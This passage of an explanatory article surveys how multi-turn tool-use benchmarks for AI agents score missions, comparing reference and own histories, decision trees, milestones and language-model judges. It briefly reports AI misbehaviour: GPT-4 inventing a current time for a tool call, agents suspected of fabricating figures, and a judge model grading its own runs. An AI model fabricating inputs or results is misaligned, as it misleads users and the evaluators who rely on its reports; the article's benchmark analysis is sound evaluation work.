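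Yu and colleagues object that simulated users make scores unstable and behave too perfectly, which makes missions easier. Gholami and colleagues found plenty of imperfections in their simulator, but many were unlike a real person's. It would repeat a sentence pattern, ask for something the agent had just provided, or mention a value that appeared nowhere in the conversation.

To reduce these faults, ToolTurns has a *checker* that looks for eleven kinds of problem in each message before it reaches the agent, and a *fixer* that rewrites any message that has one. Gholami and colleagues tested the pair on 1,272 messages from a separate set of 322 sessions. The checker flagged 543 of them (42.7%), and the fixer changed 536. A program that counts defects using fixed rules found 335 in the originals and 197 in the rewrites. By its count, 167 messages improved, 37 got worse and the rest stayed the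 same.

The fixed rules overlap with the checker's own, so this result could partly reflect the fixer learning to satisfy the test. Gholami and colleagues therefore ran a blind comparison of 120 pairs, in which human judgement favoured the rewritten message 76 times. The benefit depended on what the checker had flagged:

| Problem flagged | Rewritten message preferred |
|---|---|
| Ignores what the agent said | 26 of 34 |
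| Doesn't move the request forward | 34 of 45 |
| Repetition | 13 of 17 |
| Formulaic phrasing and nothing else | 27 of 47 |
| Too wordy | 5 of 19 |

Some messages had more than one problem and appear in several rows. Formulaic phrasing was the only complaint in about 40% of the flagged messages, and fixing it made no clear difference. Shortening wordy messages seems to have made them worse. A tester could probably drop both checks and keep most of the benefit.

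The comparison shows that the fixer improves on the simulator's first draft, but not that the result resembles a real user. Gholami and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini rate the user's side of whole conversations. Their simulator scored 0.85 out of 1, while human-written conversations from an older benchmark scored 0.77. The researchers attribute some of the gap to longer simulated conversations and more cooperative simulated users. The ratings also hardly distinguished specific users from vague ones. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32B received almost the same rating when playing the user, although 43% of GPT-4o-mini's messages contained no name or other concrete detail, compared with 19% of Qwen3-32B's.

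Even a realistic simulated user makes agents harder to compare, because its follow-ups depend on each agent's replies. One agent may score lower on the third mission because its user asked for something harder. Running every agent several times from the same opening requests would show how much scores vary between runs. A gap between two agents that is smaller than this variation is only weak evidence that one is better.

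## Deciding whose history the agent continues from

When an agent starts the third mission of a session, it reads a record of the first two. The tester decides whether that record is a reference history or the agent's own, and this decision affects what the scores mean more than any other choice does.

The agent that looked up Lisbon, Ohio, also got the closing question about rain wrong because of that mistake. With a reference history, it would fail only the first mission. The tester would put the Portuguese forecast into the record, so the closing question would test only whether the agent could find it.

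Suppose an agent completes 80% of missions when the history is correct, but only 50% once the history contains one of its own mistakes. These figures are invented, but they show what each kind of test would report:

| History | Mission 1 | Mission 2 | Mission 3 | Mission 4 | All four correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 41% |
| Own | 80% | 74% | 69% | 65% | 41% |

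The same agent's position curve is flat in one test and falls by 15 points in the other. Session accuracy is 41% in both (0.8⁴), because a session in which every mission is correct has no mistakes to carry forward. The two session figures could differ a little, since an agent may find its own correct record easier or harder to follow than someone else's. The choice of history matters most for claims about how fast accuracy declines.

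### What each kind of history costs

Reference histories make agents easy to compare. Every agent starts the third mission with the same history of the first two, so a difference in scores can't come from one agent having had an easier conversation. The tester can also run the missions in any order, or repeat one without replaying the session.

But the agent is continuing from work it didn't do. The reference history may include calls to a tool that the agent would have avoided, or present results in a style that suits some models better than others. If the tools are working software, the tester also has to make the software's state match the history. If the agent "booked" a restaurant table in the reference history, that booking must exist in the booking system, or a request to move it will fail. This kind of test also can't show whether an agent notices and repairs its own mistakes.

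Letting the agent continue from its own history avoids these problems, but the tester has to supply a tool reply for whatever the agent does. According to the code page for Tencent Hunyuan's *C³-Bench*, the saved tool results cover only the calls in the reference answers, so a tester would need a tool simulator or working software to run those missions this way.

### Two versions of the record in C³-Bench

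*C³-Bench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scores only the last mission of each test entry and supplies a correct history of the earlier missions "to prevent cascading errors". To measure an agent's accuracy on the third mission, for example, it gives the agent a correct record of the first two missions and the user's third request.

Yu and colleagues tested each agent with two versions of this record. The *short record* contains the user's earlier requests and the final replies to them. The *full record* adds the correct tool calls and what the tools returned. They included the short record because many products hide the details of earlier work from the model, which keeps its input small and its answers fast.

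The overall scores below cover the 768 entries with two to four missions. The columns for single-tool and chat missions also include opening missions.

| Agent | Overall, short → full | Single-tool, short → full | Chat, short → full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.49% → 48.96% | 54.69% → 60.16% | 70.31% → 78.13% |
| o1 | 48.18% → 55.21% | 48.05% → 54.30% | 90.23% → 93.75% |
| ToolACE2-8B | 46.09% → 48.70% | 54.30% → 62.11% | 85.16% → 84.38% |
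| watt-tool-8b | 35.03% → 40.62% | 41.02% → 61.72% | 92.19% → 78.13% |

All 19 models in the detailed results scored higher overall with the full record, by 0.9 to 11.6 percentage points. Yu and colleagues had added the tool calls to make the test harder, expecting them to lead agents into the wrong type of action. The calls probably helped partly because a final reply leaves things out. In an example on Tencent Hunyuan's code page, a user asks for five anime wallpapers and then asks who uploaded the third. The agent needs that wallpaper's ID to look up the uploader. The earlier reply happens to list the IDs, but if it had shown only the pictures, an agent with the short record couldn't have made the call.

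The temptation they expected does show up in the specialised models. With the full record, all nine general models improved on chat missions, where the right response is to reply without tools. Eight of the ten specialised models got worse on them, counting one row that seems to carry the wrong model's name, but all ten improved on single-tool missions. The simplest explanation is that seeing tool calls in the record made the specialised models more likely to call tools, which helped when a mission needed a call and hurt when it didn't. A tester who used only the short record would have rated watt-tool-8b as excellent at recognising when no tool is needed.

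The code page describes a separate run mode for each record, "ua" and "upta", and anyone reusing the benchmark has to choose between them. "ua" appears to stand for user and assistant, and "upta" for user, planner, tool and assistant.

### Counting the missions that change

GPT-4o completed 334 of the 768 missions with the short record and 376 with the full one, a net gain of 42. It might have gained 42 missions and lost none, or it might have gained and lost hundreds. To tell these cases apart, Yu and colleagues sort the missions into four groups, according to whether the agent got each one right with the short record and with the full record. The counts in this example are invented, but they fit GPT-4o's published totals:

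| | Right with full record | Wrong with full record |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with short record** | 274 | 60 |
| **Wrong with short record** | 102 | 332 |

The *volatility factor* is the share of missions whose result changed:

volatility = (lost + gained) / all missions = (60 + 102) / 768 ≈ 21%

In this example, the extra detail changed the outcome of about one mission in five, while overall accuracy rose by only 5.5 points.

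Yu and colleagues also measure the direction of the changes. Here the agent lost 60 missions and gained 102, a ratio of 0.59. An agent with few right answers has few to lose, so they divide this ratio by the share of missions that the agent got right both times (274/768). This gives what they call a *debiased descent direction* of 1.65. A higher value means a stronger tendency to lose accuracy when the tool calls are visible.

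They found that the more accurate models tended to have lower volatility, and concluded that agents do better when their earlier decisions influence them less. But some of the volatility is probably due to chance, because scores also changed on opening missions, which have no history and should be identical in the two versions of the test. GPT-4o's score on these missions fell from 73.83% to 72.66%, and that of the specialised model xLAM-2-32b fell from 72.66% to 69.53%. These are net changes of three and eight missions out of 256, so the total number of missions whose results changed may have been larger.

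An agent that gets a mission right half the time will get different results in half of all pairs of runs, even if nothing about the test has changed. A tester who wants to use the volatility factor should therefore run the short-record version twice and measure the volatility between the runs. Only volatility above that baseline is evidence of the record's effect.

### Three papers, apparently one set of missions

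GPT-4o's matching scores already suggested that C³-Bench and WildToolBench share their missions. Multi-Mission Tool Bench seems to use the same ones, as the chat scores show:

| Agent | Multi-Mission Tool Bench | C³-Bench, short record | C³-Bench, full record | WildToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 55.86% | 55.86% | 68.75% | – |
| Doubao-1.5-pro | 25.78% | 25.78% | 34.38% | – |
| GPT-4o | 74.61% | 70.31% | 78.13% | 78.13% |
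| o1 | 91.41% | 90.23% | 93.75% | 93.75% |
| ToolACE2-8B | – | 85.16% | 84.38% | 84.38% |

Mistral Large and ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-pro each have the same eleven scores in Yu and colleagues' Multi-Mission Tool Bench as they do with the short record in C³-Bench. These scores cover action types, the efficiency of multi-tool missions and kinds of dependence. The two papers also give the same error breakdown for 14 models.

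The match between C³-Bench and WildToolBench is wider. Eight models appear in both the detailed C³-Bench results and Yu and colleagues' main results for WildToolBench. Each has the same scores in both papers for the four action types and the four positions, making 64 matching figures. One of the eight is misnamed in C³-Bench, which has two full-record rows labelled ToolACE2-8B. The lower row matches xLAM-2-70B in WildToolBench.

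GPT-4o's and o1's scores differ between Multi-Mission Tool Bench and C³-Bench, perhaps because the team reran the models. If so, o1's single-tool score fell from 63% to 48% in the rerun, a larger change than many of the gaps between models.

The benchmarks' sizes are also consistent with this. Including each of WildToolBench's 256 sessions in full, and also cut short after its first, second and third missions, would give 256 entries of each length, the same number as in Multi-Mission Tool Bench. That benchmark's 1,024 entries are therefore probably 256 sessions, each included at four lengths.

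The code pages support the same conclusion. Yu and colleagues' page for WildToolBench describes the same mission-generating program as the C³-Bench page and gives the same wallpaper example, with identical ID numbers. Both data files are public, so comparing them would settle the question.

If the missions are the same, a pattern shared by all three papers, such as the low scores on missions that depend on distant information, is a single finding about one set of sessions, and any wrong reference answers affect all three. Multi-Mission Tool Bench seems to report results for the short record and WildToolBench for the full one, so if a model has different scores in the two papers, the cause may be the record it received.

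WildToolBench also appears to use reference histories. Yu and colleagues say in the main text that the agent receives the full dialogue history, but they don't specify who produced it. However, the scores match those from C³-Bench, where the history was correct, and they say on the project page that each session comes with gold-standard actions and tool results. WildToolBench's session accuracy therefore probably combines the results of four missions that the agent attempted separately, each after a correct history.

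This distorts the session figure less than it might seem to, because a session with four correct missions contains no mistakes to carry forward. It distorts the position curve more, because the agent's earlier mistakes can't contribute to any fall in accuracy between the first and fourth missions in WildToolBench. People using the same agents could see a steeper decline.

### ToolTurns: a conversation that depends on the agent

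In ToolTurns, each agent continues from its own history, so its answers stay in the conversation whether they are right or wrong. For each session, Gholami and colleagues give the agent an average of 26.5 tool functions, plus two control tools. One control tool sends the simulated user a question, and the other submits a final answer, which prompts the user's follow-up.

The drop from the opening request to the follow-ups varied widely between agents:

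| Agent | Opening request | First follow-up | Second follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 74.1% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 73.5% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.7% | 63.9% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 67.6% | 57.8% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 65.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.2% | 55.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.2% | 51.5% | 49.0% |
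| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.6% | 55.9% | 55.5% |

Most of the accuracy loss comes at the first follow-up. After that, Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.6 recover about three points, and only GPT-4o-mini loses more than three. If mistakes carried over from earlier requests were the main cause, accuracy should keep falling as they built up, as it does in the invented example above. A single drop suggests that opening requests differ from follow-ups in some other way.

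GPT-4o-mini wrote the opening requests in advance, with instructions to make them answerable using the tools provided. The simulated user wrote the follow-ups during the session. It had similar instructions, but it was reacting to what the agent had just said and may have asked for more things that the tools couldn't supply. The judge couldn't see tool replies from earlier missions, which may also have lowered the follow-up scores.

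A failure to follow the test's format can also look like a decline. In 56.1% of its sessions, GPT-OSS-120B answered in ordinary text instead of submitting its answer with the control tool, which left the mission open. Gholami and colleagues attribute part of its 16-point fall to these unsubmitted answers. A developer could probably fix this in the harness without making the model any better at conversation.

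ToolTurns is closer than a reference-history test to what a user would experience, because in real use the agent continues from its own earlier answers. It can't show how much of the decline comes from those answers, since no agent attempted the same follow-ups with a correct history.

### MemoryArena: carrying work from one mission to the next

The agents in ToolTurns can reread the whole conversation. MemoryArena tests a harder situation, in which agents lose direct access to the full record of a mission once it ends. In *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) give each agent a memory that starts out empty. After every mission, the memory is updated with what the agent did and saw. During the next mission, the agent retrieves whatever the memory system selects as relevant.

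The missions come from four areas. In the shopping chains, the agent buys products that must fit together, so it has to remember the size of a television when it chooses the stand. In group travel, people join a trip one at a time and ask for things like dinner with Rebecca on the second day, or a hotel rated higher than hers. In the web search chains, each mission adds one clue about something the agent has to identify. For formal reasoning, specialists broke arguments from mathematics and physics papers into questions that build on each other.

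He and colleagues compared three ways of remembering. The simplest puts the whole earlier record in front of each new mission. Retrieval systems store the record and look up passages that seem relevant, while memory agents rewrite it into notes or some other compact form. Most of the comparisons used GPT-5-mini as the agent. The next table shows how often it succeeded with the whole record, and with the best of the nine retrieval systems and memory agents:

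| Area | Chains | Missions per chain | Whole record | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 150 | 6 | 1% | 0% |
| Group travel | 270 | 5–9 | 0% | 0% |
| Web search | 221 | 2–16 | 6% | 28% |
| Mathematics | 40 | 2–16 | 21% | 25% |
| Physics | 20 | 2–12 | 50% | 60% |

Picking the best of nine alternatives overstates their advantage, and in mathematics and physics the gap is about two chains. Only the web search result is clearly more than noise. Web search missions produce the longest records, averaging more than 120,000 tokens per chain, which may be too much for the model to use well. In shopping, GPT-5-mini did best with the whole record, completing 58% of individual missions, compared with 27% to 56% with the other systems.

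"Success" also means different things in different areas. In shopping and travel, the agent has to get the whole bundle or plan right. In search, mathematics and physics, He and colleagues check only the last mission, so a chain can count as successful despite earlier errors. One search result fits poorly with their finding that accuracy declines along the chain. With BM25, a simple keyword-based retrieval system, GPT-5-mini got the last mission right in 28% of chains but completed only 9% of missions on average. The last mission may be easier in search because the agent has every clue by then.

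The decline along the chain fits the explanation from He and colleagues that early errors build up, but it could also have two simpler causes, longer records and later missions with more conditions to satisfy. Giving the agents a correct memory of the earlier missions would have separated the effect of mistakes from the other two.

*Harness the Memory* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to such a design. It tested 11 memory methods on identical interaction histories, so any difference had to come from the method. For a set of simulated household tasks, every method drew on the same bank of earlier attempts, including failures. Retrieving more past material helped the agents answer questions about old conversations but made them worse at tasks that required action. In the one model the researchers examined, attention shifted from the current situation to the retrieved material.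 An agent in a long session could therefore get worse even if everything in its memory were correct.

### Whether mistakes breed mistakes

A mistake in the history can lead a later mission to reuse the wrong fact, as with the Ohio forecast. It can also make the model less accurate in general, even on steps that don't use that fact. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calls this second effect *self-conditioning*.

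Sinha and colleagues looked for the effect in a simple task that required no planning or knowledge. The model received a list of words with a number for each. On every turn it had to look up some of the words and add their numbers to a running total. They counted a step as correct if the model added properly, even when the total was already wrong, so an earlier mistake did not by itself make later steps count as wrong.

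They then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was on later steps. Accuracy also fell over a long run when the history had no errors, so length alone lowers it somewhat. Errors in the history also affected larger models, but models that reasoned at length before answering largely avoided this effect.

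The experiment gives good evidence that errors in the record can cause further errors, because Sinha and colleagues controlled the errors directly. It is less certain how much this matters for tool-using agents. Adding numbers for many turns is repetitive in a way that planning a trip isn't, and errors have little time to build up in a session of three or four missions. Many current agents also reason before they act.

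Yu and colleagues cite self-conditioning to explain why agents in WildToolBench tend to repeat the type of action they have just taken. If that benchmark uses reference histories, the explanation needs adjusting, because the earlier tool calls in the record would be correct ones that the agent didn't make. The agents would then have been doing something closer to imitating whatever record they received, as the specialised models in C³-Bench seem to have done when they saw the full record.

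### Running both kinds of test

A tester can isolate the effect of carried mistakes by giving the same agent the same mission twice, once after its own history and once after a correct reference history. The agent first goes through the whole session on its own history. The tester then repeats every mission except the first, using the reference history. A four-mission session takes seven runs this way instead of four.

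Missions that follow a mistake are the most useful for comparing the two histories. If an agent completes 50% of them with its own history and 80% with the correct record, the mistakes probably account for the 30-point difference. Comparing missions that follow a mistake with missions that follow a success isn't enough, because some sessions are harder throughout and produce more failures at every position. If the agent's scores also differ between the two histories on missions that follow only successes, the style or detail of the record has an effect of its own.

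This design needs user messages that make sense after either history. Fixed messages usually do, but the tester should set aside any that an agent's own replies have made absurd. With a simulated user, the tester can save the follow-ups from the first run and reuse them. The record given to the agent should also include tool calls in both runs or in neither, because the C³-Bench results show that this choice alone can change an agent's overall score by several points.

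A tester can also plant mistakes in the reference history, as Sinha and colleagues did. For example, every agent could receive the Ohio forecast and then the question about rain in Lisbon. This shows which agents notice an error and which repeat it when all of them face the same situation. The tester has to choose plausible mistakes, preferably ones that agents made in the own-history runs.

Someone choosing an agent for a product should give most weight to the own-history scores, because real users don't get a corrected record between requests. A developer trying to improve an agent will learn more from the difference between the own-history and corrected-history scores. If accuracy falls by the same amount on both histories, the agent needs to get better at following a conversation, or the later missions are harder. If it falls only on the agent's own history, the developer should work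 on preventing and catching early mistakes.

The five main benchmarks each appear to use only one kind of history, which limits what they can show about specialised agents. The evidence that specialised agents lose accuracy faster comes from Multi-Mission Tool Bench and C³-Bench, where the history seems to have been correct every time. Mistakes carried over from earlier missions therefore can't explain the gap that Yu and colleagues found, and their results don't show whether it would be wider or narrower if the agents had to continue from their own errors.

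## Scoring a single mission

The simplest way to score a mission is to compare the agent's tool calls with one reference sequence and fail the agent if they differ. This is too strict for most multi-tool missions, because an agent can often make the same calls in a different order, or send several at once, and get the same result.

Yu and colleagues give an example in Multi-Mission Tool Bench. The user wants a presentation about the year's most popular film, and the mission takes four tools:

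| Tool | What it does | Needs output from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Creates the presentation | – |
| 1 | Gets the ranking of popular films | – |
| 2 | Gets details of the top film | 1 |
| 3 | Turns the details into slides | 0 and 2 |

If the reference sequence is 0, 1, 2, 3, an agent that gets the ranking before creating the presentation fails, even though it makes the same four calls and produces the same slides. Missions with more independent calls have many more valid orders. An agent can make the four lookups for the word "innovation" in 75 ways, because it can send them in any order and can send two or more at the same time.

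### Listing every valid path

Multi-Mission Tool Bench and WildToolBench use a *decision tree*, which contains every valid route through the mission. It takes five steps to build:

1. Experts mark which tools need another tool's output.
2. A program finds the tools that are ready, because they need no other output or because earlier calls have already supplied it.
3. The program takes any non-empty set of ready tools as the next step. If the set contains more than one tool, the agent can call them in parallel.
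4. It updates the list of ready tools and repeats the process until every tool has had its turn.
5. It goes back and tries every other choice it could have made.

In the presentation example, tools 0 and 1 are ready at the start, so the first step can be 0 alone, 1 alone, or both together. Following each choice to the end gives five paths:

| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
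| A | 0 and 1 | 2 | 3 | – |
| B | 1 | 0 and 2 | 3 | – |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The scoring program removes paths as the agent works. If the agent starts by calling tool 1 alone, paths A and C are no longer possible. If it then calls tool 0 alone, only path D is left, and the agent must call tool 2 and then tool 3. A call that matches none of the remaining paths ends the attempt, and the mission fails.

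The tree is only as accurate as the experts' markings. If they mark a dependency that doesn't exist, the program will reject orders that work.

The pseudocode in the WildToolBench paper also seems to leave out some valid paths. It keeps a path only if the number of steps equals either the number of tools or the length of the annotated answer. Suppose a mission needs three independent forecasts and the annotated answer requests them all at once. An agent that requests two forecasts and then the third takes two steps, which matches neither number. Yu and colleagues say that the method covers all valid paths, and the description in Multi-Mission Tool Bench has no such limit, so the fault may be only in the pseudocode. It would be worth testing this case before reusing the scoring program.

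### Optimal path rate and accomplished progress

The decision tree also supports two finer measures. The *optimal path rate* is the share of multi-tool missions that the agent completes in the fewest possible steps. In the presentation example, paths A and B take three steps and count as optimal. An agent that follows C, D or E still completes the mission, but in four steps. All five paths contain the same four calls, so the number of steps depends on how often the agent stops to wait for replies. WildToolBench leaves serial missions out of the rate because they have only one valid path.

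*Accomplished progress* is the share of required tool calls that the agent gets right, including those in missions it doesn't finish. If the agent calls tool 1, then tool 0, and then skips to tool 3 with invented film details, it has made two of the four required calls and scores 50%. WildToolBench reports this measure only for serial and mixed missions. The published percentages are consistent with pooling 597 calls, 544 of them from mixed missions, so a long mission appears to count for more than a short one.

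A model can score well on accomplished progress and badly on optimal path rate. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest accomplished progress of the 57 models in WildToolBench, at 63.65%. It also completed the most serial missions (62.50%), but there were only 16 of these, of which it completed 10 and the next-best models completed seven. Yet its optimal path rate was 0.00%, the same as Llama 3.3 70B's, which completed no multi-tool missions.

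Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 44% of parallel missions, so it must have taken more steps than necessary every time, most likely because it sent its calls one at a time. OpenAI's o3 (0.41%) and o4-mini (0.00%) show the same pattern. It is unclear from the scores whether these models tend to work this way or the harness prevented parallel calls. A tester can find out by running a few obviously parallel missions and checking whether the model ever sends two calls together.

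The optimal path rate is hard to interpret because it combines success with efficiency. Dividing it by the success rate separates them, as these results for parallel missions show:

| Agent | Completed | Completed in fewest steps | Share of successes in fewest steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.60% | 56.69% | 97% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 54.78% | 52.87% | 97% |
| xLAM-2-70B | 49.68% | 26.75% | 54% |
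| ToolACE2-8B | 47.77% | 26.11% | 55% |
| watt-tool-8b | 44.59% | 44.59% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43.95% | 0.00% | 0% |

By this calculation, watt-tool-8b was the most efficient of the six whenever it succeeded.

Sending calls one at a time may raise accomplished progress. If the third of four calls is wrong, an agent that sent them separately already has credit for the first two, while one that sent all four together may get none, depending on how the program treats a partly correct step.

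### Is an extra call a failure?

A decision tree allows calls in different orders but doesn't allow extra calls, even harmless ones. This may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-5 came last of the ten models compared in the WildToolBench paper on that benchmark, with a session accuracy of 5.86%, but first on the telecoms part of τ²-Bench, with 96.7%. Redundant calls were GPT-5's largest class of error in WildToolBench, at 31.67% of its failures. The paper took its scores for other benchmarks from outside sources, and the two scores aren't directly comparable, because a WildToolBench session requires four successes and the missions are different.

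The published error shares make it possible to estimate how much this matters. GPT-5 failed 521 of the 1,024 missions, 165 of them because of redundant calls. The next table shows what would happen if every such failure became a pass:

| Agent | Published accuracy | Accuracy if redundant calls don't count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5 | 49.1% | 65.2% |
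| Claude 4 Sonnet | 56.5% | 63.7% |
| ToolACE2-8B | 54.6% | 57.6% |
| xLAM-2-70B | 48.7% | 51.0% |

Changing the rule on extra calls moves GPT-5 from more than five points behind the specialised ToolACE2-8B to more than seven points ahead, so the rule can decide whether a general or a specialised model looks better.

These figures are upper limits, because some of the redundant calls may have done harm. The category also seems to include more than extra calls. Llama 3.3 1B completed no single-tool or multi-tool missions and had no errors in tool names or parameters, which suggests it hardly ever called a tool, yet Yu and colleagues attributed 20% of its failures to redundant calls.

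A sensible rule is to fail an agent for extra calls that change data and to count extra lookups separately. A second restaurant booking is clearly a failure, but looking up the same forecast twice only wastes a little time and money. An extra lookup can even be good practice. The agents in ComplexMCP that checked out without looking in the cart would have done better with one more call, and penalizing extra lookups would discourage agents from making such checks. Chat missions are meant to detect unnecessary calls, so it makes sense to record any call an agent makes when the user has only said thank you.

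### Evidence graphs

*Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measures efficiency separately from success. Its benchmark, TAE-Bench, came out in November 2026 and tests 27 models on 191 long tasks. One program checks whether the final answer, file or state is correct. Another compares the agent's calls with an *evidence graph*, a map of the facts, intermediate results and changes that can contribute to a solution.

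The graph describes what the agent needs to establish and leaves the choice of tools open. To audit an expense claim, for example, an agent may need the total from a photographed receipt. It gets credit whether it looks at the photo, runs text recognition on it or writes a script. Three experts solved each task independently to collect the evidence. The graphs contain 11,846 items, about 62 per task.

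Each call gets one of four labels:

- **Effective:** it supplies a new piece of evidence, or prepares for a later call that does.
- **Repeat:** it uses the same tool and the same values as an earlier successful call.
- **Error:** it doesn't run successfully.
- **Redundant:** it runs, but contributes nothing that the graph recognises.

The *effective interaction rate* is the share of calls with the first label, averaged over the tasks that the agent solved. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 93.2% of the routine tasks with a rate of 81.8%, so nearly one in five calls on its solved tasks earned no credit. Extra calls are evidently normal for strong current agents, and exact matching would count many of these successes as failures. The rate also shows differences that accuracy does not. On the harder strategy tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3.1-Pro both solved 28 out of 43, but Astra averaged 26 calls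 per task and Kimi averaged 62.

An evidence graph can miss useful exploration that its authors didn't anticipate. Liu and colleagues plan to check the labels against human judgement and would accept a program that misses up to 10% of the useful calls, so small differences in the rate mean little. The method is also expensive, with the benchmark costing about $12,000 to build and run.

TAE-Bench tests single tasks, but one graph could cover a whole session. If the agent looked up the Lisbon forecast again at the end, the repeated call would lower its efficiency score but would not make the mission fail.

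### Checking the final state

A tester can ignore the agent's tool calls and check only what they changed, as ComplexMCP does. τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, does the same with its customer database, according to Gholami and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks. This scoring method allows the agent to take any route, make harmless lookups and recover from errors.

Checking the final state of the database works well for bookings and cancellations, but it can't assess a request for information. A weather lookup doesn't change the database, so an agent that did nothing would pass. The check also can't detect when an agent makes the right booking but tells the user the wrong time.

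In a session, the tester should save the state before each mission and check only what changes during it. Otherwise, after one wrong booking in the first mission, every later mission would be scored as a failure. The tester still has to decide how to score a mission that builds on an earlier mistake. If the agent books the wrong restaurant and later correctly moves that booking, the user still doesn't have the right table. Someone choosing a product would count two failures, while a developer looking for the cause would count one.

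### Milestones and forbidden events

*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2025) combines checks on the final state with checks along the way. The benchmark, developed at Apple, has 1,032 scenarios. Each has handwritten *milestones* (events that must happen), and some also have *minefields* (events that must not happen).

In one scenario, the user asks the agent to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. There are four milestones:

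1. The phone's settings show that cellular service is on.
2. The agent searches for the contact, before or after the first milestone.
3. The agent calls the message tool with the right values, after the first two milestones.
4. The message database contains the right phone number and roughly the right text.

The scoring program compares each milestone with each turn of the conversation and rates the similarity from 0 to 1. It then finds the best match that respects the required order:

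score = M⁺ × [M⁻ = 0]

Here M⁺ is the average similarity to the milestones and M⁻ is the similarity to the minefields. The bracket equals 1 if no forbidden event occurred and 0 otherwise, so a single forbidden event reduces the score to 0.

An agent that tries to send the message first, gets an error, turns on the service and tries again can still earn full marks. Milestones don't measure efficiency, which Lu and colleagues track separately by counting turns.

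Minefields are useful when the agent lacks a tool it needs. In one scenario, the agent has to calculate a length of time but cannot find out the current time. GPT-4 made up a current time and passed it to the tool that calculates time differences. That call was a minefield, so GPT-4 scored zero.

Partial credit complicates session scores because the tester has to decide what score counts as a pass. For example, an agent that turned on the service and found the contact but never sent the message would score about 0.5. Only full marks would make sense as a pass in this case. Minefields catch only the mistakes that someone has thought to forbid.

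Milestones and decision trees share a weakness when missions are linked, because the calls an agent needs depend on the information it already has. If it found a contact's number in an earlier mission, it doesn't need to search again, but a milestone that requires the search would lower its score. Giving the agent a reference history avoids this problem, because the person writing the milestones knows exactly what that history contains. If the agent continues from its own history instead, it may have already fetched a five-day forecast where the reference answer requested one day, and could then answer the next question correctly without a call.

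### Using a language model as the judge

ToolTurns uses a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, to judge whether the agent fully met the user's need, based on the user's request, the conversation about it and the tool replies. This method can accept any way of meeting that need and, unlike a check of tool calls, also assesses what the agent told the user.

Gholami and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with human ones and found a *kappa* of 0.68. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

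κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the judge and the humans each passed 60% of missions, they would agree on 52% by chance, and a kappa of 0.68 would mean that they agreed on about 85%. That is enough to detect large differences between agents, but a gap of two or three points could come from the judge. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, was also one of the nine agents tested, so it scored its own missions.

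The judge treats tool replies as true, even when they are wrong. In one session, a time zone converter didn't account for daylight saving time. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed this and gave the user the correct Pacific time, but the judge failed it for contradicting the tool. In another session, a phone database didn't return Samsung's entry. Opus told the user that the database was unreliable and described the Galaxy S23 from its own knowledge, and the judge passed it. A tester should decide in advance whether an agent may answer from its own knowledge and include that rule in the judge's instructions.

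The judge can't see earlier tool replies, which is its most serious flaw for dependent missions. In one session, a user asked what was in a cryptocurrency wallet, and Gemma 4 correctly reported 2.50 ETH and 3,000 USDC. When the user then asked for a breakdown of the assets in the Ethereum wallet, the tool returned an empty list, and Gemma repeated the earlier figures. The judge marked the figures as fabricated, although a tool had returned them one mission earlier. The answer may still have been wrong, because Gemma didn't mention that the two tool replies conflicted, but the judge's reason was false.

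Gholami and colleagues searched the judge's explanations for words such as "fabricated" and found them in 7.3% of failed opening missions and 16.5% of failed follow-ups. Averaged over the nine agents, about 32% of opening missions and 41% of follow-ups failed, so the judge alleged fabrication in roughly 2% of all opening missions and 7% of all follow-ups. If all the additional accusations were mistaken and those missions deserved to pass, they would explain about half of the average drop in accuracy after the opening mission. The real share is probably smaller, since agents may also fabricate more as a conversation goes on. A tester could measure that share by having the judge score the same follow-ups again with the tool replies from the whole session and counting the verdicts that change.

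### Dialogue quality is not mission success

The same judge also rated each ToolTurns session for consistency, relevance, efficiency, correctness and adaptability. The combined score had a rank correlation of only 0.23 with mission success, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. With only nine agents, a correlation that small is indistinguishable from zero.

GPT-5.4-mini had the best quality score and the second-worst success rate. In 63 sessions, it failed all three missions but scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for quality. In one of these, it gave up on the Samsung question three times and scored 0.925.

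The scoring instructions help explain this. They give an agent that never uses a tool full marks for efficiency "even if tools should have been used". An agent that reuses no facts from tools also gets full marks for consistency, since it has nothing to contradict. GPT-5.4-mini made the fewest tool calls of the nine agents and answered 28.3% of opening requests without using any tools. It succeeded on only 44.3% of those requests. Quality scores can help a developer understand how an agent behaves, but they shouldn't replace mission success or be averaged with it.

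### How the methods would disagree

Suppose the user in the Lisbon session has asked for a table at a particular restaurant at eight on 13 June. The four methods that decide success would treat some ordinary behaviour differently:

| What the agent does | Decision tree | Final state | Milestones | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches twice, then books the right table | Fail | Pass | Pass | Probably pass |
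| Enters the date wrongly, gets an error, then books the right table | Fail | Pass | Pass | Probably pass |
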